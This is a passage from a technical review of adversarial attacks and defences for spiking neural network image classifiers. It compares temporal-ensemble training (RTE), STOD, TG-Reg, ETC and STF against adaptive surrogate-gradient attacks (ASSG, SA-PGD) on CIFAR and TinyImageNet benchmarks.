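| Triangles of 30 widths, from 0.1 to 3 | 16.16% | 27.06% |

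The stronger attacks lower both columns, but SR's lead shrinks only from 12.4 to 10.9 points. If SR worked mainly by pushing neurons out of the training surrogate's window, the wider triangles should have removed most of that lead.

The evidence for MPD-SGR is weaker. Jiang and colleagues tested it with the training surrogate and with BPTR, but not with a range of widths. Transfer attacks were weaker than white-box attacks, as they should be. The extended version also reports that the method passes the five-point checklist for gradient masking, but that checklist can miss a weakness to other surrogates, as it did for Özdenizci and Legenstein's networks. One of the five results is also doubtful, because accuracy under an attack with an unlimited budget fell only to random guessing (10% on CIFAR-10), when such an attack should succeed on nearly every image.

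Testing TGO's robustness requires longer attacks as well as averaging over its noise. On CIFAR-10 with RAT, TGO's accuracy fell from 38.07% after 20 steps of PGD to 33.13% after 40, so the attack was still getting stronger after 20 steps. To address such concerns, Wang and colleagues use APGD and multi-targeted PGD, which aims at several wrong classes. Against TGO, both attacks average over three noisy runs. The table gives the results of these attacks on adversarially trained WRN-16 models on CIFAR-100 (T = 4, ε = 8/255).

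| Attack | No further defence | SR | TGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, 7 steps | 9.34% | 14.48% | 18.93% |
| APGD, 40 steps | 3.62% | 7.20% | 7.53% |
| Multi-targeted PGD, 7 steps | 10.01% | 16.88% | 21.23% |
| Multi-targeted PGD, 40 steps | 3.92% | 7.33% | 7.40% |

After 40 steps, SR and TGO still have about twice the robust accuracy of adversarial training alone, so some of their gain remains under these attacks. But TGO's lead over SR shrinks from more than four points to less than half a point. The same TGO network had 12.91% accuracy under ordinary 40-step PGD, compared with 7.40% under the multi-targeted attack.

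Three runs are also very few to average over. In the earlier example of a noisy pixel gradient, averaging 16 draws gave the correct sign 91% of the time, but averaging three would give it only 72% of the time. Wang and colleagues do not report varying the surrogate in these attacks, and they did not test TGO with Square Attack.

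## Treating time steps as an ensemble

An SNN makes a prediction at every time step and outputs the average, so it can be treated as an ensemble of T classifiers that share their weights. An ensemble can withstand an attack that fools some of its members if the others don't fail on the same perturbation. Robust Temporal self-Ensemble (RTE) applies this idea to adversarial training and slightly improves on TRADES. It is unclear whether the improvement comes from differences between the time steps or from each step becoming more stable. Other methods train the time steps to make similar predictions, which seems to contradict the ensemble argument.

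### The average of T predictions

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting the Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off of SNNs by Robust Temporal Self-Ensemble*, call the network's prediction at each step a temporal sub-network. The sub-networks use the same weights, and each starts with the membrane potentials left by the step before, so they are not independent. But they differ even when the input is constant. The earlier example neuron with an input of 0.69 fires at steps 2 and 4, so the next layer receives different spikes at odd and even steps.

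Cross-entropy is a convex function of the outputs, so the loss of the average output is never greater than the average of the losses at each step. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one's output is higher by 4 at step 1 and lower by 2 at step 2. The loss for a margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), which gives 0.02 and 2.13, or 1.07 on average. The average margin is 1, which gives a loss of 0.31. Because this margin is positive, the network classifies the image correctly even though step 2 is wrong.

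A network with a margin of 1 at both steps would have the same output and the same loss of 0.31, so the difference between 1.07 and 0.31 does not mean that disagreement helped.

Under attack, the inequality extends to

worst loss of the average ≤ worst average loss ≤ average of each step's worst loss.

The last quantity is the largest because the attacker can use a different perturbation for each time step, whereas a single altered photograph has to work against every step. Training can therefore protect the output by protecting each step separately, although a network's average could also be robust even if some of its steps are fragile.

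### Strong members and conflicting weaknesses

An ensemble needs members that are hard to fool individually and do not share weaknesses. Suppose a network has four steps, each with a margin of 1, and an attack lowers the margin at one step by 3. If the other steps are unaffected, the average margin is still 0.25 and the prediction stays correct. If the attack lowers all four margins by 3, the average falls to −2.

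Wang and colleagues draw on two ensemble defences for ANNs. TRS trains the members to have different gradients, and DVERGE reduces the overlap between their weaknesses. In undefended SNNs, the time steps probably share many weaknesses, since the one-step attacks of Kang and colleagues fooled the whole network on most images.

However, different weaknesses are not always enough. Under the usual limit on each pixel's change, an attacker may alter every pixel, and so can attack two steps at full strength at once if they are sensitive to different pixels. The table shows this for a linear network with two time steps and four pixels. In every row, an attack aimed at either step alone lowers that step's margin by 4ε.

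| Margin gradients at steps 1 and 2 | Loss of margin at step 2 when the attack targets step 1 | Loss of average margin under the best joint attack |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4ε | 4ε |
| (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 2) | 0 | 4ε |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 2ε |

In the second row, an attack on one step does not transfer to the other, but the average is no more robust than when the steps are identical. Only the conflict in the third row improves robustness, because the attacker would have to change the last two pixels in opposite directions. This protection disappears on event data, where TG-Attack can change each frame separately.

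### Robust Temporal self-Ensemble

RTE measures shared weaknesses with a transferability matrix. Let p_t(x) be the class probabilities at step t, and x′_t the image within the perturbation budget that shifts them most. The matrix entry for steps t and m is

L(t, m) = D( p_m(x), p_m(x′_t) ),

where D is a distance between probability distributions. The diagonal entries show how far an attack can shift each step's own prediction, and the others show how far that attack shifts the predictions at other steps.

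By the triangle inequality, the distance between an attacked prediction and the correct label is at most the clean prediction's distance from the label plus the shift the attack causes. RTE therefore trains the network to be accurate at every step and to keep all entries of the matrix small.

With T = 4, filling the matrix requires four separate attacks. Each is expensive because the batch normalisation layers need the whole sequence, so even an attack on one step must run all four. RTE saves time by attacking one randomly chosen step per training iteration:

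1. Choose a step m at random.
2. Start from a random point within the budget and use PGD to increase the KL divergence between p_m(x) and p_m(x′).
3. Run the attacked image through the network and measure the shift at every step, not only at m.
4. Update the weights to reduce the loss

(1/T) · Σ_t [ CE( p_t(x), y ) + γ · KL( p_t(x) ‖ p_t(x′_m) ) ].

The coefficient γ controls the weight on stability relative to clean accuracy, like λ in TRADES.

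The published formula has KL(p_t(x) ‖ y) in place of the cross-entropy term. This would make the loss infinite, because the label y gives every wrong class a probability of zero while the network gives it a positive one. Reversing the arguments makes the divergence equal to the cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues almost certainly used cross-entropy, since they took their label loss from temporal efficient training (TET), which applies it at each time step.

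With a single time step, RTE is essentially TRADES. With more steps, it differs from TRADES by attacking one step's prediction instead of the average and by penalising the shift at each step. A run that made only one of these changes would show which matters more.

### Results and sweeps

The table gives results at T = 4 for SEWResNet-19 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (ε = 8/255) and SEWResNet-20 on TinyImageNet (ε = 4/255). AT is standard adversarial training, and SR is sparsity regularisation. All models were trained with the TET label loss and the same perturbation budget as in the test. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy under any of six attacks: FGSM, PGD with 10 or 50 steps, two versions of 50-step APGD, and Square Attack. The gradient attacks use both surrogates and RGA.

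| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 79.04% | 26.92% | 51.82% | 13.08% | 42.36% | 10.93% |
| RAT | 80.24% | 31.71% | 54.99% | 17.34% | 46.58% | 16.78% |
| AT with SR | 78.55% | 41.21% | 51.72% | 18.57% | 43.10% | 17.22% |
| TRADES | 81.80% | 34.68% | 56.97% | 17.39% | 47.76% | 16.59% |
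| RTE | 81.90% | 36.38% | 59.50% | 17.77% | 50.46% | 17.80% |
| RTE with SR | 80.85% | 40.31% | 58.10% | 19.95% | 48.78% | 20.15% |

RTE and TRADES are both much better than standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, RTE beats TRADES by 2.5 points in clean accuracy and 0.4 points in robust accuracy. With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone gives each robust accuracy a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, RTE's robust accuracy is 1.7 points higher than that of TRADES, but its clean accuracy is almost the same.

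SR has a larger effect on robust accuracy than RTE does. On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training with SR is slightly more robust than RTE with SR (41.21% vs. 40.31%), but its clean accuracy is 2.3 points lower. On the other two datasets, RTE with SR is the most robust method and has higher clean accuracy than TRADES.

The attacks reveal some gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, for example, the AT network kept 41.87% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 32.66% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Against RTE, Square Attack was not stronger than PGD on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, but on TinyImageNet it reduced accuracy to 22.24%, compared with 26.19% under PGD. APGD was stronger than both in every case, so the table is more informative than the PGD results alone.

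Wang and colleagues also varied γ and compared RTE with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. RTE had the better trade-off throughout, especially on CIFAR-100. They measured the trade-off by adding clean and robust accuracy. This is a crude score, since TRADES's 74.4 on CIFAR-100 is about the same as the score of an undefended network with 74% clean accuracy and no robustness.

Increasing T from 4 to 12 improved this score for AT, RAT, TRADES and RTE, and RTE had the highest score at every T. Because all four improved, the benefit of extra steps does not depend on RTE's ensemble objective. More steps may give a finer output and higher clean accuracy, but they may also make surrogate gradients less accurate, which would weaken the attacks. Longer simulation therefore needs testing with a stronger method such as ASSG.

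### Different weaknesses or more stable steps?

Wang and colleagues computed transferability matrices for AT, RAT, TRADES and RTE on CIFAR-10 with T = 8. For all four methods, attacks transferred less between time steps that were further apart. RTE's entries were among the lowest both on and off the diagonal, which they interpret as evidence that its steps are more robust and more diverse.

Low off-diagonal entries could also come from greater stability alone. Consider three hypothetical networks:

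| Network | Shift at the attacked step | Shift at another step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| B, more stable | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| C, more diverse | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

Both B and C have lower off-diagonal entries than A. In B, every prediction is twice as stable as in A, but attacks transfer between steps just as easily. Dividing each off-diagonal entry by the diagonal entry for the step it affects, L(t, m) / L(m, m), would distinguish B from C.

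RTE's loss does not directly reward diversity. It trains every step to predict the same label and to stay stable under the same attacked image, so a network with identical, perfectly stable steps would fully satisfy it. Wang and colleagues plotted the features at steps 2, 3 and 4 and found tighter class clusters with RTE than with AT. They describe this as better consistency, which fits the idea that each step has become more stable.

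The linear example with separate pixels shows that even low ratios would not prove that the average is more robust. A more direct test would compare the worst loss under one shared perturbation with the average loss when each step has its own. A large difference would mean that the steps' weaknesses conflict.

### Gradient collinearity and STOD

Under direct encoding, the steps have little reason to differ because they all receive the same image. Zhang, Hu and Min (2026), in *Breaking Gradient Temporal Collinearity for Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, argue that this makes the network fragile. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a sum of one contribution G[t] per time step. Gradient temporal collinearity (GTC) measures how closely these contributions point in the same direction:

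C(i, j) = ⟨G[i], G[j]⟩ / ( ‖G[i]‖ · ‖G[j]‖ ).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, averaged over all pairs of steps. The average is 0.8 to 0.9 for direct encoding and 0.2 to 0.3 for rate encoding, according to a summary of *Breaking Gradient Temporal Collinearity for Robust Spiking Neural Networks* on the website Paper Notes.

The summary also gives an approximate upper bound on the sharpest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights:

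T · (largest ‖G[t]‖²) · [1 + (T − 1) · (largest C)].

When T = 4 and the gradients have equal length, lowering the largest C from 0.85 to 0.25 halves the bound. Zhang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the training failures that led them to develop dominant singular deflation (DSD).

This explains robustness only indirectly, because the bound concerns changes to the weights and an attacker changes the input. Part of the difference between the encodings also follows from arithmetic. In a fully connected first layer, each step's weight gradient is the product of an error signal and the input, so

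C(i, j) = (cosine between the error signals) × (cosine between the inputs).

Direct encoding makes the second cosine exactly 1. With Poisson encoding and pixels of brightness 0.5, half the inputs spike at any one step and a quarter spike at both of any two steps, so the cosine is about 0.5. Random inputs therefore lower GTC in this layer even if they don't improve robustness.

Zhang and colleagues reduce collinearity with structured temporal orthogonal decorrelation (STOD), which transforms the image differently at each step. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and multiplies it by an orthogonal matrix learned for that step. Because the matrix is orthogonal, it neither amplifies nor shrinks the image. The matrix for the first step starts as the identity. An extra penalty keeps the transformed inputs from becoming similar across steps.

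On CIFAR-10, the best patch size was 8 × 8 pixels. With three colour channels, each patch has 192 values and each matrix has 36,864. The matrices for four time steps therefore add about 0.15 million parameters, but the user can remove them after training. The table gives accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255 with the matrices removed.

| Dataset | Undefended | Best earlier defence compared | STOD |
|---|---|---|---|
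| CIFAR-10 | 0.03% | 28.35% | 32.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.19% | 8.49% | 13.13% |
| ImageNet | 0.01% | 6.39% | 6.44% |

Accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 was 36.72% with the matrices kept and 32.97% with them removed, so most of the robustness remains when every step receives the original image again. This is hard to explain if the robustness comes from an ensemble whose steps receive different versions of the image. The matrices may instead act as data augmentation that helps the network learn more stable weights, or the trained steps may still differ in ways that do not depend on the input.

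The gain is also close to that of DSD, which does not transform the input. On a CIFAR-10 network with the same undefended accuracies under attack, DSD reached 31.44% accuracy under PGD and 90.21% on clean inputs, compared with 32.97% and 91.43% for STOD. On ImageNet, STOD's accuracy under PGD was only 0.05 points higher than that of adversarial training.

The Paper Notes summary reports that STOD also remained robust under black-box attacks and RGA. This makes simple gradient masking less likely, but attacks using a wide range of surrogates would be a better test. Measuring the collinearity of the input gradients would show whether STOD produces the gradient conflicts that protect an average.

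### Temporal sensitivity and TG-Reg

*On the Role of Temporal Granularity* takes a different approach and limits how sensitive each time step is to its own input. Let s be the input at step t and δ a small perturbation. The change in the prediction is approximately

KL( p_t(s) ‖ p_t(s + δ) ) ≈ ½ · δᵀ F_t δ,

where F_t is the temporal sensitivity. It equals the average of the product of ∇ log p_t(y | s) with its own transpose, over classes y drawn from the network's prediction. In statistics, F_t is known as the Fisher information matrix. A regulariser, TG-Reg, penalises it at every step, so the network does not have to train on attacked images.

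The supplement to *On the Role of Temporal Granularity* derives F_t from second derivatives and drops one term to reduce computation. That term averages to exactly zero because the class probabilities always sum to 1, so dropping it is exact, although the supplement calls it an approximation. The derivation is approximate because it is restricted to small perturbations and, in an SNN, uses surrogate gradients.

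Low sensitivity can also result from overconfidence. With two classes and a margin of m, F_t is proportional to p(1 − p) times the squared gradient of m, where p is the correct class's probability. At m = 2, p(1 − p) is 0.105. Multiplying all outputs by ten raises the margin to 20 and the squared gradient a hundredfold, but p(1 − p) falls so far that the product drops from 0.105 to about 0.0000002 times the original squared gradient. This scaling changes no predictions, so the network is exactly as vulnerable as before. Temporal sensitivity therefore cannot replace an attack as a measure of robustness.

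The supplement reports PGD tests of a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 (T = 4) at several values of the penalty weight λ, but it does not give the attack budget or number of steps for these tests.

| Penalty weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92.40% | 0.31% |
| 80 | 91.90% | 0.23% |
| 100 | 90.89% | 4.25% |
| 150 | 88.32% | 4.04% |
| 200 | 85.23% | 4.00% |

Robust accuracy never exceeds 4.25%. Raising the weight from 100 to 200 lowers clean accuracy by 5.7 points without improving robustness. The sudden rise in robustness between weights of 80 and 100 is hard to explain if robustness depends smoothly on the penalty. This sweep gives little reason to rely on the penalty alone, although the abstract reports that the method consistently outperforms earlier defences.

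TG-Reg makes individual time steps less sensitive but does not make their weaknesses differ. This can still help. In the linear example, halving every gradient halves the damage to the average, whether or not the steps share weaknesses.

### Training the steps to agree

Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Improving Stability and Performance of Spiking Neural Networks through Enhancing Temporal Consistency* that differences between time steps are a problem because conflicting predictions produce conflicting gradients during training, and a few badly wrong steps can spoil the average during inference.

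Their enhanced temporal consistency (ETC) loss adds a penalty for each step t:

the average of KL( p_m ‖ p_t ) over all other steps m.

The method divides the outputs by 4 before calculating the probabilities, so that the penalty accounts for similarities between classes and not only the top prediction. It blocks gradients through p_m, which makes the other steps' predictions fixed targets for step t. The ordinary cross-entropy loss keeps the average close to the correct label.

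ETC improves clean accuracy most on event data, where the time steps receive different inputs. It raised accuracy from 78.28% to 83.3% on N-Caltech101, an event-camera version of an object recognition dataset, and by 2.5 points on CIFAR10-DVS. It also let a network trained with several steps perform well when tested with only one.

Other work also favours agreement between time steps. Wang and colleagues group a 2025 ensemble method by Yongqi Ding and co-workers with ETC, and criticise both for neglecting diversity between steps. In *Stable Spike*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a logical AND to find spikes that persist across time steps. For example, a neuron that fires at every step keeps its spike, while one that fires only at steps 2 and 4 does not. They aim to preserve the stable part of the representation and improve recognition.

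In *Training High Performance Spiking Neural Network by Temporal Model Calibration*, by contrast, Yan, Wang and colleagues start from the view that diverse outputs at different time steps can improve performance, and that existing training produces too little diversity.

These positions are easier to reconcile if agreement refers to predictions and diversity refers to gradients. Two time steps can both give the correct class a margin of 1 even if opposite pixel changes would make them fail. A consistency penalty on clean images does not rule this out. But if the penalty made the steps' outputs match on every image within the perturbation budget, the steps would have the same weaknesses there.

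### Temporal feedback and varied spike patterns

The encoding layer can also make a network's time steps differ. He does this with a threshold that falls over time by a learned factor. If the threshold falls from 1 to 0.66, a feature value of 0.8 produces no spike at the first step but one at the second. The steps then carry different information about the same image, without randomness.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *STF*, use feedback instead. Shallow-level temporal feedback (STF) adds the encoding layer's previous spikes, after a learned convolution, to its current membrane potential:

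V(t) = (share of the old potential) + I(t) + W · S(t−1).

STF also adds a position code that tells the network which time step it is processing.

With direct encoding and a reset to zero, a neuron in the encoding layer repeats the same cycle after every spike. Over four steps, it can produce only five patterns: 0000, 0001, 0010, 0101 and 1111. Feedback breaks this cycle and makes all 16 patterns possible. Zheng and colleagues measure the variety of patterns with spike entropy, which is zero if every neuron has the same pattern and reaches its maximum of T bits, where T is the number of time steps, if all patterns are equally common. Five patterns allow at most 2.32 bits, and STF reached 2.57 bits on CIFAR-10 with Spikformer, a spiking transformer.

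If varied spike patterns were the source of robustness, the largest increases in entropy should bring the largest gains under attack. The Spikformer results on CIFAR-10 do not show this:

| Time steps | Entropy, direct | Entropy, STF | PGD, 50 steps, direct | PGD, 50 steps, STF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.46 | 22.38% | 26.96% |
| 4 | 1.44 | 2.57 | 17.68% | 20.05% |
| 6 | 1.53 | 4.37 | 19.11% | 21.97% |
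| 8 | 1.66 | 4.93 | 22.04% | 22.56% |

Entropy rises most at T = 8, where the gain in robust accuracy is only 0.5 points, and least at T = 2, where the gain is 4.6 points. Clean accuracy improves at every T, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. On the other two spiking transformers in the comparison, most gains under 50-step PGD are below 3 points, and a few are slightly negative.

At T = 6 and the largest budget, STF raised Spikformer's accuracy from 24.93% to 40.56% under FGSM, but by only 2.9 points under 50-step PGD. This suggests that STF mainly makes a single gradient step less effective.

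The attacks may have been weak. An undefended transformer with eight time steps kept 58.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM with a listed budget of 0.3. Accuracy that high would be surprising if the budget were 30% of the brightness range. The attack may have used poor gradients, or the budget may refer to rescaled pixel values.

Changing the temporal pattern can also damage useful information. On CIFAR10-DVS, STF lowered Spikformer's clean accuracy from 77.3% to 71.4% with ten time steps. It lowered a second transformer's from 76.1% to 56.3% with 16 steps. Zheng and colleagues think STF interferes with the timing already present in event data, and recommend it only for still images.

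The network may make little use of spike timing even with feedback. Randomly reordering neurons' spikes in time lowered the CIFAR-100 accuracy of another transformer, QKFormer, by 0.77 points with direct encoding and 1.20 points with STF (T = 4). QKFormer was somewhat more sensitive to spike order with STF, but it kept almost all of its accuracy in both cases.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

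A fair comparison would use one architecture and one form of adversarial training to train three versions, one with a penalty for disagreement between predictions, one with a penalty for similar input gradients, and a control with neither. All three should have the same number of time steps and be tuned to the same clean accuracy. Each should be trained several times, since many of the differences reported so far are only one or two points.

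The attacks should target the averaged output, using several surrogates, and each time step's prediction separately. If diversity protects the network, the averaged output should be much more robust than the best individual step. If the steps have simply become more stable, their robust accuracies should rise along with that of the averaged output.

A further test would let the attacker perturb each time step separately, even on still images. Such an attack is unrealistic for a photograph, but it removes the need to find one perturbation that works at all steps. Robust accuracy should then fall sharply if conflicts between steps provide most of the protection, and much less if each step is stable on its own.

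## How reported robustness holds up under stronger attacks

On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of four common forms of adversarial training is 13 to 16 points lower under the adaptive attack ASSG with the optimiser SA-PGD than under APGD with the surrogate gradient used in training, though the ranking of the four methods stays the same. The robust accuracy of a network built from a different kind of spiking neuron drops from about 22% to about 1%. Most other SNN defences have not yet been tested against attacks this strong.

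### Signs of gradient masking

Many SNN papers look for gradient masking with a checklist of five warning signs:

1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
3. A larger perturbation budget does not make the attack stronger.
4. An attack with no budget limit fails on some images.
5. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.

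A perfect white-box attack would never produce any of these signs. But a network can pass all five tests and still give the attacker poor gradients, especially if the tests are lenient. The black-box test in *HIRE-SNN* used adversarial examples from a copy of the same network trained with a different random seed. A surrogate gradient that works badly on the target probably works badly on the copy too, so both attacks may be weak for the same reason.

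Wu and colleagues judged that randomised smoothing coding passed the tests with larger attack budgets because accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. This judgement is too generous, since an unlimited attack should bring accuracy close to zero. They also argued that the fifth sign could appear only if gradient attacks found no adversarial examples at all.

Square Attack is a better black-box test because it needs neither gradients nor a substitute network. Andriushchenko and colleagues used a single run of it to bring robust accuracy close to zero for one ANN defence on which gradient masking had made PGD ineffective. However, *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) reports that Square Attack was weaker than 500-step PGD against most ANN defences on CIFAR-10, although it was stronger on MNIST.

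SNNs often show the opposite pattern. The table gives accuracy under both attacks in Wang and colleagues' RTE experiments (T = 4, ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on TinyImageNet). MPPD is the penalty on changes in membrane potential.

| Training | CIFAR-10, PGD, 50 steps | CIFAR-10, Square | TinyImageNet, PGD, 50 steps | TinyImageNet, Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 41.87% | 32.66% | 22.17% | 12.47% |
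| AT with MPPD | 41.96% | 31.43% | 21.98% | 11.14% |
| RAT | 44.41% | 41.99% | 27.32% | 17.99% |
| AT with SR | 50.82% | 49.36% | 25.46% | 18.55% |
| TRADES | 45.37% | 46.53% | 26.08% | 20.39% |
| RTE | 46.33% | 47.05% | 26.19% | 22.24% |

On TinyImageNet, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy by 4 to 11 points more than PGD for all six methods, even though the PGD figures are the lowest from several gradient approximations. This is a sign that the gradients PGD uses are unreliable. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack is not stronger than PGD against TRADES or RTE. But TRADES still loses 13 points there under ASSG, so that result doesn't prove the gradients are reliable.

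### How ASSG sets the surrogate's sharpness

To measure how much gradient a sharp surrogate withholds from neurons far from the threshold, Wang and colleagues, the same group that developed RTE, define the gradient-vanishing degree. For a neuron at a distance x from its threshold, it is

G(x) = ∫ g(t) dt, from −|x| to |x|,

where g is a surrogate whose total area is 1. G is the share of that area that lies closer to the threshold than the neuron does. It is near 0 for a neuron under the surrogate's peak and near 1 for a neuron far out in its tail. For the arctangent surrogate with sharpness α,

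G(x) = (2/π) · arctan(παx/2).

At α = 2, a neuron at a distance of 0.1 has G = 0.19, and one at a distance of 0.5 has G = 0.64. At α = 20, the values are 0.80 and 0.96.

The adaptive sharpness surrogate gradient (ASSG) sets an upper bound A on the average G and gives every neuron the sharpest surrogate that respects it. For the arctangent, this means

α = (2/π) · tan(πA/2) / (average distance to the threshold).

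With A = 0.87, α is about 3.07 divided by the average distance. The bound holds because G is concave, so its average over an attack cannot exceed its value at the average distance.

The attack estimates the average distance as it runs. For each image, neuron and time step, it keeps a running average M of the distance and a running average D of how far the distance strays from M. At every iteration, it updates them as follows:

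M ← 0.9 M + 0.1 |V − θ|

D ← 0.9 D + 0.1 · | |V − θ| − M |

α = 3.07 / (M + 1.5 D)

The D term widens the surrogate for neurons whose distance fluctuates. If the distances are steady, a neuron at a distance of 0.1 gets α = 30.7 and a surrogate gradient of 0.63, while one at 0.5 gets α = 6.1 and a surrogate gradient of 0.13. The closer neuron therefore passes five times as much gradient, compared with about three times as much under a fixed α of 2.

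M starts at 1, so every surrogate starts wide and sharpens over the first few dozen iterations. That starting value still has a weight of 35% after 10 iterations but only 0.5% after 50. This probably explains why the loss rises more slowly with ASSG at first than with the training surrogate or with HART, which combines firing rates and spike timing, and why ASSG overtakes both later.

The number of attack iterations also matters for older comparisons, which often stopped after ten. RGA and PDSG outperformed the training surrogate in the papers that introduced them, but did worse in most of these tests, which ran 100 iterations. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two methods did better in the earlier comparisons because they make faster progress in the first iterations.

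The theory bounds how much gradient a neuron loses but doesn't prove that the remaining gradient points in the best direction, so the case for ASSG depends on its experimental results.

### SA-PGD

PGD moves every pixel by a full step at each iteration, even if the pixel's gradient keeps changing sign. Stable adaptive projected gradient descent (SA-PGD) takes smaller steps where the gradient is inconsistent. With g as the gradient for a pixel, it computes

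m ← 0.5 m + g / ‖g‖₁

v ← 0.8 v + g² / ‖g²‖₁

x′ ← Π( x′ + clip( η · m/√v, −η, η ) ),

where a tiny constant keeps the division from failing and η follows the same schedule as in APGD. The momentum m grows when successive gradients agree and shrinks when they cancel, while v grows either way. The clipping stops any pixel from moving by more than η in one iteration.

As written, the norms sum over all pixels. A typical step on a CIFAR-10 image would then be only about 2% of η, and the clipping would hardly ever matter. Dividing by the average over pixels instead gives the behaviour that Wang and colleagues describe. A pixel whose scaled gradient is always +1 then moves by about 0.89η per iteration, while a pixel whose scaled gradient alternates between +1 and −1 moves back and forth by only 0.30η.

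SA-PGD improves on APGD only when the gradients are good enough. Against an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, replacing APGD with SA-PGD raised the attack success rate from 84.06% to 88.44% with ASSG, but lowered it from 75.38% to 75.11% with the surrogate gradient used in training.

Wang and colleagues credit the clipping for SA-PGD's advantage over a similar attack based on Adam, a common training optimiser. The Adam-based attack started quickly but later fell behind APGD. But according to their supplement, it also used different momentum settings and no gradient normalisation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the clipping.

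### What happens to AT, RAT, SR and TRADES

Wang and colleagues don't say whether their attack success rates count images that were misclassified before the attack. They almost certainly do, which makes robust accuracy 100% minus the success rate. In their RTE paper, an adversarially trained network of the same design kept 26.92% robust accuracy under 50-step APGD. The 75.38% success rate of 100-step APGD implies a robust accuracy of 24.62% if it covers all images, and 19.37% if it covers only those first classified correctly. The first figure is closer to the RTE result, and counting all images also gives the better match for RAT, SR and TRADES.

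The table uses that conversion. All networks are SEWResNet19 on CIFAR-10 (T = 4, direct encoding, ε = 8/255), and both attacks ran for 100 iterations.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Success, training surrogate with APGD | Success, ASSG with SA-PGD | Implied robust accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 78.69% | 75.38% | 88.44% | 24.62% → 11.56% |
| RAT | 80.03% | 70.81% | 86.44% | 29.19% → 13.56% |
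| AT with SR | 77.93% | 60.82% | 77.00% | 39.18% → 23.00% |
| TRADES | 81.06% | 66.27% | 79.56% | 33.73% → 20.44% |

Under the stronger attack, AT and RAT lose more than half of their measured robustness, and SR and TRADES lose about 40%. SR is still the most robust and AT the least, so the ranking under the ordinary attack was correct, but the robustness figures were too high for all four. RAT's lead over AT shrinks from 4.6 points to 2.0.

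On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from 11.8–17.2% to 6.8–12.3%, and TRADES overtook RAT. The ordinary attack was most misleading on CIFAR10-DVS (VGG-9, T = 8), where all four methods scored between 63.7% and 65.8%. Under ASSG and SA-PGD, TRADES still scored 63.2%, but AT dropped to 50.9%.

Much of the gain in attack success on CIFAR-10 comes from choosing a better surrogate. Against the AT network, SA-PGD succeeded on 75.11% of images with the training surrogate, 84.04% with an arctangent at the best single sharpness, and 88.44% with ASSG, which adapts the sharpness to each neuron. This adaptation therefore accounts for about a third of the improvement.

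ASSG also makes the choice of surrogate function less important. Across five shapes, attack success rates ranged from 77.90% to 84.04% with a fixed sharpness and from 86.82% to 89.53% with ASSG. The triangle did best with ASSG, slightly ahead of the default arctangent.

These figures are still upper bounds on true robust accuracy. In the supplement, Wang and colleagues show that raising the weight on D from 1.5 to 3.5 increases the attack's success rate against the AT network from 88.44% to 89.30%. The loss under ASSG begins to level off only after about 1,000 iterations, ten times as many as in the main tests.

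### Other neurons, depths and encodings

The size of the overestimate depends on the network's design. All networks in the next table were trained with standard adversarial training and attacked at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The integrate-and-fire neuron is a LIF neuron without the leak.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Success, training surrogate with APGD | Success, ASSG with SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
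| LIF, T = 4 | 78.69% | 75.38% | 88.44% |
| LIF, T = 8 | 78.98% | 70.06% | 79.74% |
| Integrate-and-fire, T = 4 | 77.21% | 75.38% | 90.47% |
| Parallel spiking neurons, T = 4 | 77.37% | 78.49% | 98.56% |
| LIF, T = 4, SEWResNet43 | 74.80% | 72.79% | 91.43% |
| LIF, T = 4, Poisson encoding | 71.81% | 59.55% | 62.84% |

Parallel spiking neurons lose almost all of their apparent robustness under stronger attacks. These neurons have no reset, so the network can compute all time steps at once. A learned T × T matrix mixes the inputs from different steps, and each step has its own learned threshold. Methods based on ordinary neuron dynamics work poorly or not at all on them. BPTR and RGA cannot run, and HART with SA-PGD succeeded on only 43.43% of images. Testing with HART alone would have given a robust accuracy of 56.57%, when the true value is at most 1.44%.

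One likely reason is the scale of the membrane potentials. Learned weights and thresholds can spread them over a much wider or narrower range than the training surrogate was designed for, and a surrogate of fixed width then misses the neurons that matter to the attack. ASSG adjusts its width to the potentials' actual distances from the threshold.

More time steps seem to improve robustness. Under the strongest attack, implied robust accuracy is 11.56% at T = 4 and 20.26% at T = 8, a larger gap than under the ordinary attack. This goes against the idea that longer simulation only weakens the attacker's gradients. However, ASSG also backpropagates through more steps at T = 8, and the comparison covers one pair of networks per dataset.

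On CIFAR-10, the deeper SEWResNet43 looked slightly more robust than SEWResNet19 under the ordinary attack, with 27.21% accuracy compared to 24.62%. Under ASSG with SA-PGD it was less robust, with 8.57% compared to 11.56%. On CIFAR-100, the deeper network was more robust under both attacks.

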